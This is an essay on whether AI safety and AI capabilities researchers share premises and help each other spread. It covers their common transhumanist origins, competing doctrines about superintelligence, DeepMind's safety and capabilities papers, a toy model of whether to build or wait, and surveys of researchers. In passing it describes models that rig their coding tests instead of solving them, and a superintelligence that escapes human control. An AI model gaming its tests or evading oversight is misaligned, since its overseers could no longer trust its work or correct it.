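# Do AI Safety and AI Capabilities Research Share Assumptions and Reinforce Each Other?

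## The claim and the two communities it concerns

AI capabilities researchers try to make AI systems able to do more. AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing harm, and worry most about large-scale or catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. The two groups have shared employers and funders, some of their leading figures came out of the same internet forums, and a number of people have belonged to both.

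In a 2022 essay, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, the blogger Scott Alexander noted how odd it is that people who build AI go to the same parties as people who think AI may kill everyone, when oil companies and environmentalists don't mix that way. His explanation was largely tactical: the safety side had more to lose than to gain from a quarrel with the companies most willing to listen to it. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from AI Impacts, offers another reason. It argues that the two sides are philosophically close because both think humanity's long-term goal should be a technological utopia, while Exxon and Greenpeace share nothing similar.

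Relations between the two camps have changed somewhat since 2022. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March protest against the AI race outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, one of the "frontier labs" (the companies that train the most capable models). But some critics still hold that the two camps share a single worldview and that each helps the other to spread. If they are right, a person who campaigns against dangerous AI may be helping to bring it about.

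### The basic terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Organisations with money at stake have used narrower or vaguer definitions, several of which appear in Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition." A system could generate $100 billion in profit and still fail at much intellectual work, so when a safety researcher and a company executive both say that AGI is near, they may mean different things.

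The term "Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI) appears to have been coined separately by a researcher writing about the risks of future technologies and by a later co-founder of a company that set out to build AGI. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin wanted a less provocative title for a book they were editing, provisionally called "Real AI". Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Some years after that exchange, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technologies and their risks, which is the earliest use he knows of.

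Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, dates the classic argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence to 1965. The statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make." He assumed that each round of improvement would be big enough to sustain the next, and a reader who expects diminishing returns can reject that assumption. Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagreed about whether AI would bring such a sudden change.

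Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who is now the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, made an early attempt at the problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Its abstract describes the AI field's goal as understanding intelligence and creating a mind at or above the human level, which is what capabilities research pursues. It then raises "another question", whether that mind would benefit the world or harm it, and safety research works on that question.

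A lab doing capabilities research today might give a language model thousands of programming tasks and reward it whenever its code passes the tests, so that the model learns to finish longer and harder jobs. A different team, doing safety research, might read the reasoning the model writes out as it works, looking for signs that it will rig the tests instead of solving the task. But a model that has stopped rigging its tests is also a better programmer, and a customer would pay more for it.

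### The warning and the programme

"AI safety" can refer to a belief or to an activity, and arguments about it go wrong when the two are confused. The belief is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity. Critics call people who hold it "doomers". The activity is a programme of research and grants. Its largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $530 million into it since 2016, according to Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. Justen discloses working at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds.

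Goertzel backs a good part of the programme but rejects the warning. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his answer to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he grants that nobody can rule out extinction but denies that this makes it likely. To the argument that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans, he replies that builders will not draw one at random but will start from some version of human values and from the purpose of serving at least some people. This answers the random-draw argument, but it does less to answer the worry that builders will aim at human values and miss, which is the worry that alignment research exists to address. Goertzel also works on that problem. His team is designing a system called Hyperon for what he describes as self-understanding and moral agency, and he runs a conference series on beneficial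 AGI.

People can also accept the warning about AI without fully endorsing the research programme. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that "we need to shut it all down", a demand that more funding for alignment research would not meet. Some people go further and distrust the research itself. Rudolf and Florence, in an essay on what could go well with AI, mention a view that even direct alignment work should stay unpublished because it might speed up the creation of unaligned AI.

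The building side is split in a similar way. Accelerationists want advanced AI as fast as possible, or at least oppose slowing it. Many engineers who do capabilities research hold no such view and simply regard it as a good job. Justen reserves the word "tribe" for people who see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core assumptions about it, and have events, funders or forums in common. He adds that you can't tell exactly what someone believes from their tribe. The two camps in this dispute are tribes in his sense, and each is much smaller than the field around it.

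### Memes and memeplexes

People who say that the camps help each other spread often borrow their vocabulary from biology. Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a belief, that passes from one mind to another by imitation. Memes that pass more easily become more common over time. Dawkins also thought that memes could spread in groups, such as belief in God and belief in hellfire, which each give people a reason to keep the other. Later writers shortened his phrase "co-adapted meme complex" to "memeplex", which Susan Blackmore made familiar in *The Meme Machine* (1999).

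Two memeplexes about AI might share the beliefs that AGI is possible and that it is coming soon. One might also include the beliefs that nobody knows how to align it and that everyone's life is at stake. The other might include the beliefs that whoever builds it will shape the future and that every year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. The shared beliefs are part of what the AI researcher Jan Kulveit means by calling the two memeplexes symbiotic.

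The standard objection is that minds do not copy ideas the way cells copy genes. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that one thing is a copy of another only if the information that makes them alike comes from the original. This is true when a cell copies DNA, but when a person takes up an idea, much of the information comes from the person, who rebuilds the idea from fragments, guesses and prior beliefs. For example, someone asked to reproduce a hand-drawn five-pointed star will tidy up the wobbles, because they already know what stars look like.

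This is a strong point in the case of AI. Some people took Good's argument as a reason to build the machine and others took it as a reason to stop, depending on the beliefs and values they already held. So "memeplex" is useful as a loose name for beliefs that tend to spread together, but it can't support precise predictions about which beliefs will prevail.

The success of an idea also does not show whether it is true. Germ theory and astrology both spread widely. Proof that warnings of extinction help AI companies raise money would not make extinction any more or less likely. An idea's spread is evidence about its truth only when people adopt it because they have checked it, and finding that out requires looking at how they came to believe it.

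### The mailing lists

The two camps have a common origin in the transhumanist community around the magazine *Extropy*, where people already talked about memes. Max More and Tom Morrow published its first issue in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Bostrom writes that the institute brought together scattered groups of futurists and helped the "formation of novel memetic compounds", and he thinks its email list mattered more than its conferences. More's version of transhumanism stressed "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and had a libertarian streak that he later toned down.

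*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, began with about 130,000 messages that some 2,000 people wrote over roughly eight years, on Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality and politics as well as AI. It now includes the successor list and holds about 256,000 messages from 20 years. Its roll of notable members includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson, but not Shane Legg. Justen says that Legg was on the list too, and he may well have been, but his link through Goertzel, who employed Legg and took the term AGI from him, is better documented.

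The early members wanted superintelligence quickly, though it is less clear who they all were. Justen quotes Yudkowsky declaring in about 1998 that reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible" was "the Interim Meaning of Life". (The Singularity here means the moment when self-improving AI transforms the world within a very short time.) Rudolf and Florence trace the AI safety movement to a second list, SL4, where Yudkowsky and others discussed an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe and, they say, aimed for both. On this account, the safety movement began among people who were trying to bring about superintelligence.

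Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually, and for a while he seems to have held both positions at once. Goertzel remembers that Yudkowsky visited Webmind, the New York company where Goertzel was trying to build AGI, in 2000. He had come to persuade the company to stop, perhaps, or at least to think much harder about safety, but he also showed Goertzel a programming language called Flare, which he was developing to create AGI himself. This is a rival's recollection a quarter of a century later, but it fits the written record. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on engineering safe minds to Goertzel's 2005 book, and Goertzel was for a time head of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

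Four veterans of the list, including More and Yudkowsky, met online to debate the future of AI shortly before Mindplex published *An extropian festival* in January 2026. They still talk to each other, which is roughly Alexander's puzzle again.

This history explains why the two camps share a vocabulary and why introductions came easily, including some that led to the founding of AI companies. It cannot show that they believe the same things now, since Yudkowsky himself reversed his view of how fast AI development should go. The lists were also never the whole of AI. University computer scientists drove the field for decades, as Justen points out, and most of them did not need the Extropians to persuade them that machines might think.

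### Three separate claims

The charge that AI safety and AI capabilities are two sides of one coin combines three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

The shared-premises claim is that the two camps reason from the same beliefs about AI and the future. AI Impacts makes a version of it in its remark about technological utopia. The claim is about what people think, so researchers can test it against surveys and the camps' own writings.

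The mutual-reinforcement claim is that the spread of each camp's ideas causes the other's to spread. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* asserts one half, that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The other half, that progress in AI convinces more people of that risk, needs separate support. Each half requires evidence that something happened because of the other camp's ideas and would not have happened anyway, which is much harder to establish than a similarity between the two camps' ideas.

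The technical-overlap claim is that safety research often makes AI more capable and that capabilities research often helps safety. It concerns methods and results, and its truth does not depend on either community's published statements of belief.

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, an oil geologist and a climate scientist can agree about how much carbon a reserve holds and what burning it would do, without their agreement affecting whether anyone drills there. Safety and capabilities researchers could likewise share the premise that AGI is near without affecting the size or methods of each other's field.

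One group can reinforce another without sharing its assumptions. American gun sales jumped in the winter of 2012–13, when Congress was considering new restrictions. The campaign for gun control helped to sell guns, although the buyers did not share the campaigners' outlook and the campaigners had not contributed to the design of rifles.

Safety and capabilities research can overlap without sharing assumptions. For example, a researcher who expects AGI in three hundred years, if ever, might work out how to make a chatbot follow instructions reliably, because unreliable chatbots give people bad medical advice. A company then adopts the method because customers like it. The safety work has made a product more capable, though nobody involved has a view about superintelligence or has persuaded anyone else to adopt one.

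The independence of these claims matters because writers on both sides treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Someone shows that Yudkowsky and the founders of a lab once believed the same things, and concludes that the lab exists because of his warnings. Someone else shows that a safety technique improved a product, and concludes that safety researchers secretly want what accelerationists want. In both cases the evidence supports the first statement, but the second needs a separate argument.

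## Which premises the two sides share and where they part

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* is the plainest statement of the claim that AI safety and capabilities researchers share premises. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, published the essay in 2023 as a reply to Scott Alexander. Jeffrey Heninger almost certainly wrote it. The essay ends by urging people to think harder about futures without AGI, and in its newsletter for April to June, AI Impacts (2023) credited "Jeffrey" with a post making that plea.

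Heninger says both camps believe that humanity should work towards a utopia built on technology and that AGI is the best means of getting there. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to align AGI with human values. The shared belief depends on how a person answers four questions: whether humanity should have long-term goals at all, whether those goals should be utopian, whether the problems in the way are mostly technological or mostly social, and whether AGI is the best means of solving them. Heninger's own answers are yes, yes with caution, some of each, and no. He thinks reasonable people can disagree on all four, and says that people outside the two camps do, while safety and capabilities researchers tend to give the same answers. If anything, he finds the safety researchers' futurism more extreme.

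Heninger then sorts environmentalists by what they think of a parallel belief, that society should have abundant energy and that fossil fuels are the best way to get it. Degrowth environmentalists want less economic activity and reject the goal of abundant energy. Alternative-energy environmentalists share that goal but want to reach it with solar, wind, nuclear or geothermal power. Clean-fossil-fuel environmentalists accept that the world will go on burning coal and gas, and they work on sulphur scrubbers, pipelines that spill less and carbon capture. Only this last group belongs to a "fossil fuel community", and Heninger would not be surprised if someone who had worked on pipeline safety went on to found a fracking company. He argues that AI safety researchers are in the same position as this group. He thinks AI lacks a counterpart to the solar engineer, someone who wants long lives and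 cheap energy and works on them directly, without assuming that AGI must come first.

The comparison with pipeline inspectors fits a safety team inside a frontier lab. It fits Yudkowsky much less well, because he wants governments to shut down AI development, and pipeline inspectors do not usually want the oil industry shut down. One reader of the AI Impacts essay went further than Heninger and called AGI "essentially a trap that never goes well". The same reader argued that degrowth would now kill billions of people who depend on energy, whereas giving up AI would still do little harm because nobody depended on it yet. Dependence on AI is growing every year, however, which weakens that argument. Heninger reports an impression from inside the community and offers no data on how researchers answer his four questions.

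### Five premises

The belief Heninger describes is really several beliefs, and people can hold some of them without the rest. With the ones he leaves implicit added, the common view comes to this:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It is near: years away, or a couple of decades at most.
3. It will be enormously powerful, enough to overturn the present economic and military order.
4. Someone will build it, whatever any one company or country decides.
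5. Done well, it is the best route to a great future.

The 2026 conference paper *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* is a useful guide to who accepts which premises. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, who wrote it, work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company, so they have a stake in the debate.

The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues call it, holds that the first country or company to build superintelligence wins a "decisive strategic advantage". On this view, AI takes over AI research, so even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses the same systems for weapons research and can disarm its rivals while losing little itself. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity loses control of the superintelligence and dies out or is permanently subjugated. Amadori and colleagues find that the two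 doctrines largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance. Both also hold that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to restrain it. They disagree about whether someone will learn to control such a system before someone builds it.

The replacement doctrine is a looser family of views. Its adherents expect AI to take over some or most of the work people do now, and a few expect it to take over nearly all. But they think there will still be sovereign states, an economy with labour and capital, and a human species.

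| Premise | Those racing to build superintelligence | Those who warn of extinction | Those who expect AI to replace workers within the existing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Yes | Yes | Often yes, though many think it needs new scientific breakthroughs |
| It is near | Yes | Mostly yes | Mostly no |
| It will be enormously powerful | Yes | Yes | Not to that degree |
| Someone will build it | Mostly yes | Divided; campaigners for a halt think governments can prevent it | Not a pressing question |
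| Done well, it is the best route to a great future | Yes | Divided | They expect large benefits, but from automation of a familiar kind |

People who warn about AI disagree on the last premise. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book on extinction with Yudkowsky, thinks an amazing future requires superintelligence. Surprisingly, Heninger doubts this, despite giving much milder warnings.

These columns describe positions, and people can hold views from more than one. According to Amadori and colleagues, Aschenbrenner (a former OpenAI researcher who wrote *Situational Awareness*), Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, each fit one doctrine neatly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not. Amadori and colleagues cite his essay on export controls for the dominance doctrine and his essay on AI's benefits for the replacement doctrine, and they also list his estimate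 of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. Many adherents of the dominance doctrine also see a substantial chance of disaster. The paper provides stronger evidence that the arguments overlap than that people divide into three groups.

### Agreeing on more than the subject

A critic could easily dismiss these shared premises, because opponents in any dispute must agree about a great deal to have anything to argue over. Two people bidding for the same house both think it exists and is worth having, but nobody concludes that they share a worldview. If the five premises are like that, listing them only identifies the subject of the argument.

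A shared premise does little to tie the safety and capabilities camps together if nearly all well-informed people outside them accept it too. The premise that AGI is possible in principle comes close to this, since many sceptics allow that it could come after further breakthroughs. The claims that AGI is near and that it will overturn the existing order are more contested. Amadori and colleagues cite LeCun, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher François Chollet, who all said in 2023 or 2024 that they doubted more of the same methods would produce AGI soon. LeCun, who has a Turing Award, put the chance of extinction at zero.

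The most developed alternative comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products with it, and the slow process of people and institutions changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the factory around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades too. They also deny that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power, and think people can keep control by fairly ordinary means such as monitoring, limits on access and fail-safes.

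Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view has little reason to race for superintelligence or to call for an emergency halt. The two camps' agreement is informative because Narayanan and Kapoor, who know the technology and have seen the same results, reject a premise that both camps need. In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject considerably more of what the camps share. Some people who expect rapid progress also take Narayanan and Kapoor's view seriously. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on what might follow human-level AI, allows that AGI may turn out to be a normal technology, with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

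Events in 2026 have weakened part of the sceptical case. The replacement doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, holds that AI will not produce breakthroughs on its own. Genewein and colleagues list achievements that include candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science, by AI from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also list a proof about how the equations of fluid flow can break down and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. It is difficult to describe all of these achievements as automation of existing tasks.

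A new theorem does less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because their main argument concerns adoption, and a theorem does not show that hospitals or courts will reorganise any faster. Their argument looks weakest for AI research itself, where the adopters are a few companies that badly want the tool and have no outside institution to persuade. If AI can speed up AI research, the slow pace of change in hospitals will not hold that back. Physical limits may apply even there. Genewein and colleagues note that a machine can propose a new law of nature at digital speed but has to wait for chemical reactions or the weather to test it.

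None of this makes the shared premises suspect. Two groups can share a contested belief because one influenced the other, or because both saw the same evidence. Genewein and colleagues present evidence that could impress someone with no ties to transhumanism. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for decades, spending on hardware has lately grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. These multiply to about 11, which they round down to a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

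### One company, two starting points

Google DeepMind's staff have set out the common premises in two long documents that start from opposite ends.

The earlier paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is a safety plan that rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop. The first is that today's methods will continue to drive progress. The second is that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable humans. The third is that the timing is very uncertain, but powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. The fourth is that AI that automates research could set off a feedback loop of accelerating progress. The fifth is that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, as long as the computing and research effort behind them grow gradually.

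Most of that list could go straight into a pitch to investors. Shah and colleagues need it for another purpose. If today's methods hit a wall before AI became dangerous, they write, much of their research would lose its relevance, because there would be much less to defend against. The case for their safety programme therefore gets stronger as the forecast for capabilities gets more optimistic, which is an odd position for a safety programme to be in. (Work on pipeline leaks also matters more the more oil there is.)

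The assumption that AI will progress roughly continuously, without sudden jumps, matters most to the safety side. If it holds, researchers can try their methods on weaker systems and fix problems before they become more dangerous. Shah and colleagues concede that if AI leapt in one step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human labour obsolete, they would very probably have missed some major problem. Someone who expects such a leap can accept the rest of their plan and still think it will fail. Safety researchers therefore disagree about this assumption with one another, as well as with the builders.

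Shah and colleagues also grant two points that accelerationists make. The first is that premature regulation can do more harm than good. They cite the airline industry, where deregulation brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. They make an exception for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because these must be addressed before anyone observes them. For example, Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule that out by calculation. The second point is that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a less careful developer races ahead.

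In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues start from the capabilities side, asking how AI might get from roughly the level of a median human to superintelligence. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They consider four routes: scaling up existing systems, finding a new paradigm, combining huge numbers of AIs into collectives, and letting AI improve AI. To keep the paper to its subject, they take it as a working assumption that researchers will solve safety and alignment well enough, though they add that this is "by no means a given, nor is it a light assumption".

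Shah and colleagues assume rapid progress and work on making it safe, while Genewein and colleagues study that progress on the assumption that safety is handled. Three people, Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, co-wrote both papers. Genewein and colleagues assume safety to limit their paper's scope, not as a prediction, so it would be unfair to call them complacent. They point out that poor alignment could itself hold capabilities back, since nobody can hand research over to a system they can't control.

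Still, neither group offers a worked-out method for aligning a superintelligence, and the extinction camp says nobody has one. Shah and colleagues leave risks specific to superintelligence for later research, and hope that each generation of aligned AI will help to align the next. Genewein and colleagues start from the assumption that this has worked.

The pair shows that people doing safety work and people studying capabilities at one frontier lab reason from the same assumptions about the future, but it can't show that safety researchers elsewhere do too.

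### Build or wait: an illustration

People who share nearly all of these premises can still reach opposite conclusions about what to do. A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates how.

Suppose that a good outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. A developer can build advanced AI now or hold off. If it builds now, the risk of catastrophe is *p*, so:

Value of building now = 1 − *p*

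If it waits, there is a chance *r* that others build anyway, with a risk of catastrophe *s*. If they don't, the developer builds later, at a risk *q* that the extra time has reduced. A good outcome that comes late is worth a little less, so the formula multiplies it by a discount *d*:

Value of waiting = (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*d* + *r*(1 − *s*)

An optimist and a pessimist about alignment might both put the chance that others will build at one half (*r* = 0.5) and think that delay would reduce the value of a good outcome by a tenth (*d* = 0.9).

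| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if built now (*p*) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Risk if built after a delay (*q*) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Risk if others build (*s*) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Value of building now | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Value of waiting | 0.78 | 0.34 |

An optimist and a pessimist about AGI agree that it is possible, that it could bring either a wonderful future or a catastrophe, and that somebody else may well build it. They also want the same things. The optimist should build AGI and the pessimist should wait only because they disagree about how dangerous it is.

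Believing that someone will build it anyway can reverse a pessimist's decision. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting stops being the better choice once the chance that others will build passes about 91%. Beyond that point, a person who thinks building now carries a 90% risk of catastrophe should still build, because they think leaving it to others carries a 95% risk. This is the race argument, and it shows how someone who sincerely expects catastrophe could end up running an AI company.

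The optimist builds whether or not rivals do. Even with no rivals, waiting is worth only about 0.86, because delay loses more value than the small gain in safety adds. If delay loses no value (*d* = 1), the optimist should wait too, provided the chance that others will build is below 20%.

The value of *r* partly depends on what developers do, though the formula treats it as outside their control. When a company builds because it expects others to, it gives them more reason to build too. Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenged the premise on these grounds in a 2023 article for *TIME*. According to the AI Impacts newsletter's summary, she argued that AI is probably not an arms race, and that if it is one, people should try to get out of it. Someone who agrees with Grace will try to lower *r* through treaties or regulation before choosing between the two options in the table.

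### Facts or values

Grace (2025) thinks that differences like the one between the optimist and the pessimist account for most of the dispute. In *Winning the power to lose*, Grace argues that accelerationists and their opponents are mostly on the same side, since "we all benefit from not being dead". In an ordinary political fight, the winner gets something the other side did not want it to have. Here, if the accelerationists win but are wrong about the danger, they gain the power to bring about an outcome they would hate as much as anyone. On this view, the two camps need to find out who is right about the risk, which beating the other side would not settle.

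Several readers of the essay on the forum LessWrong thought this left something out. Adam Kaufman observed that two people can agree about the odds and still choose differently. Some would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of aligned superintelligence, while others would refuse a 10% risk of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. Another commenter, Knight Lee, replied that in practice accelerationists tend to think the risk is low. Some accept that it is high and race anyway, but usually because they expect a worse future if a rival country gets there first, which is also a factual belief.

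Matthew Barnett, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, answered as an accelerationist. He said his disagreements often come down to values, such as how much it matters if a slowdown delays medicines that would have saved people's ageing parents and billions of others. In the calculation above, that disagreement is about *d*.

Another commenter, Logan Riggs, reasoned that about 1% of the world's people die each year, so if only people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point. By this calculation, the discount of 0.9 corresponds to a delay of about ten years. Michael Dickens objected that the result changes completely once future generations count, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing, and a year's delay is trivial by comparison. Barnett replied that unborn people are only potential people, and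 that whether they ever exist depends on choices we have yet to make.

A deeper disagreement is over what counts as a catastrophe. Barnett is largely impartial between humans and AIs in the distant future, though he still wants people alive today to survive and thrive. He thinks AIs capable of long-term planning would probably matter morally even if their desires looked bizarre to us. A commenter writing as "lumpenspace" went much further and called more intelligence good "up to the point where there is only intelligence". People with such views see positive value in a world where AI has replaced humanity.

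Suppose the future everyone else hopes for is worth 1, a world of AI successors is worth *v*, and delay discounts both in the same way. On the pessimist's numbers, building now is worth 0.10 + 0.90*v* and waiting is worth 0.34 + 0.61*v*, so building now is better if *v* is above about 0.83. A person could therefore accept all the pessimist's estimates and still want to build at once, but only if they thought losing humanity to AI was nearly as good as the future everyone else hopes for. The comments under Grace's essay show that some people hold something like this view, but not how common it is, and Grace wrote only of "most of us".

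Even this disagreement is partly about facts. Knight Lee pointed out that people who welcome AI successors tend to picture minds that feel happiness or care about truth and beauty, whereas a misaligned system might use the universe's resources to increase some arbitrary number. Barnett's view does not depend on AIs having such minds, because he values complex preferences whatever they are for. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that someone who values such preferences could still find some AI-run futures many times better than others, and would then have their own reason to care which kind of AI gets built.

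## What surveys show about who holds these premises

Heninger relied on his impressions as an insider, and nobody seems to have put his four questions to a large sample since. But several surveys have asked AI researchers, and safety researchers in particular, when AGI will come, whether today's methods can produce it, how likely it is to end in disaster, and how fast people should build it. The results seem to conflict. In one survey, over half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of something like human extinction, while in another, 3% named it as their biggest worry.

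### AI researchers in general

Katja Grace has led four rounds of a survey of researchers who publish at the leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which was conducted in 2024 but not published until September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, highlights two of its results. Over half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so a wish to promote an employer's product can't explain much of this concern. Alexander also says that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. The survey shows that many outsiders are concerned, but comparing the two groups would require insiders'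 answers to the same question.

The wording of that question matters a good deal. In the previous round, 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the version they were asked. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

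Question wording has an even larger effect on support for the premise that AGI is near. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend as a considered view. AI Impacts notes that these two questions always get very different answers. The same survey can therefore be cited for or against the claim that AI researchers expect AGI within a generation.

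Heninger describes people who hope for something wonderful and fear something terrible. Many AI researchers outside the two camps fit that description. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. These figures imply that about a third of all respondents were optimists who took disaster seriously. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

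*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites another survey with a similar result. Bao and colleagues studied 2,352 AI scientists and classed 40.9% of them as seeing both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. This mixture of high hopes and serious fears is therefore too common among AI scientists to distinguish the two camps from their colleagues. It is also a much weaker belief than the premise that AGI is the best route to a great future.

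### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI-related papers on a large preprint server. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Their sample was broader than that of AI Impacts, and included scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of the respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI.

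The UCL team sorted 3,718 answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" by hand into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, which a safety researcher might reasonably count with existential risk.

This result is compatible with AI Impacts' result. A person can think that misinformation is already doing damage, put the chance of extinction at 10%, and still answer "misinformation" in the UCL survey. AI Impacts asks everyone who gets the question to estimate the chance of extinction, including people who had never thought about it. The UCL team counted only the worry each person put first, and the answers were spread across so many worries that none got more than 11%. The 3% figure therefore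 doesn't show that researchers dismiss extinction, any more than the 10.6% figure shows that nearly nine in ten of them dismiss malicious use.

The low figure is evidence against a simple reading of AI Impacts' result, though. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of about 800 million people now alive, and someone who firmly believed in that chance would be unlikely to put misinformation first. Different people answered the two surveys, but both samples are large and date from the same year. Most likely, many researchers who write down 10% have not made that number part of how they think about their field, whereas safety researchers have built their careers around it.

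O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' method on other grounds. They say that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, that it hides how uncertain and divided they are, and that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says it valued its own respondents' answers for what they reveal about present worries, regardless of how well they predict the future. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics in general that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its survey. Grace and colleagues also checked whether some groups were more likely than others to take part. The gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts suggests that the UCL team is right to distrust them. Unreliable forecasts are less of a problem for the shared-premises claim, which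 is about what researchers believe, whether or not they are right.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude in the UCL paper that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. This is harder to accept, because they infer it from answers to a question about worries, which can't reveal how powerful people expect AI to become. Some respondents plainly do see AI as normal technology. One complained that people fail to see that current AI is just "a fancy description of various statistical methods". But another, whom the team counted under jobs, feared mass unemployment because "this time there may be no way out", which doesn't sound like the same view.

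Closed questions can also produce alarming numbers when they set a low threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual. The examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. An expert could expect losses on that scale without accepting any of the five premises.

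### Safety researchers

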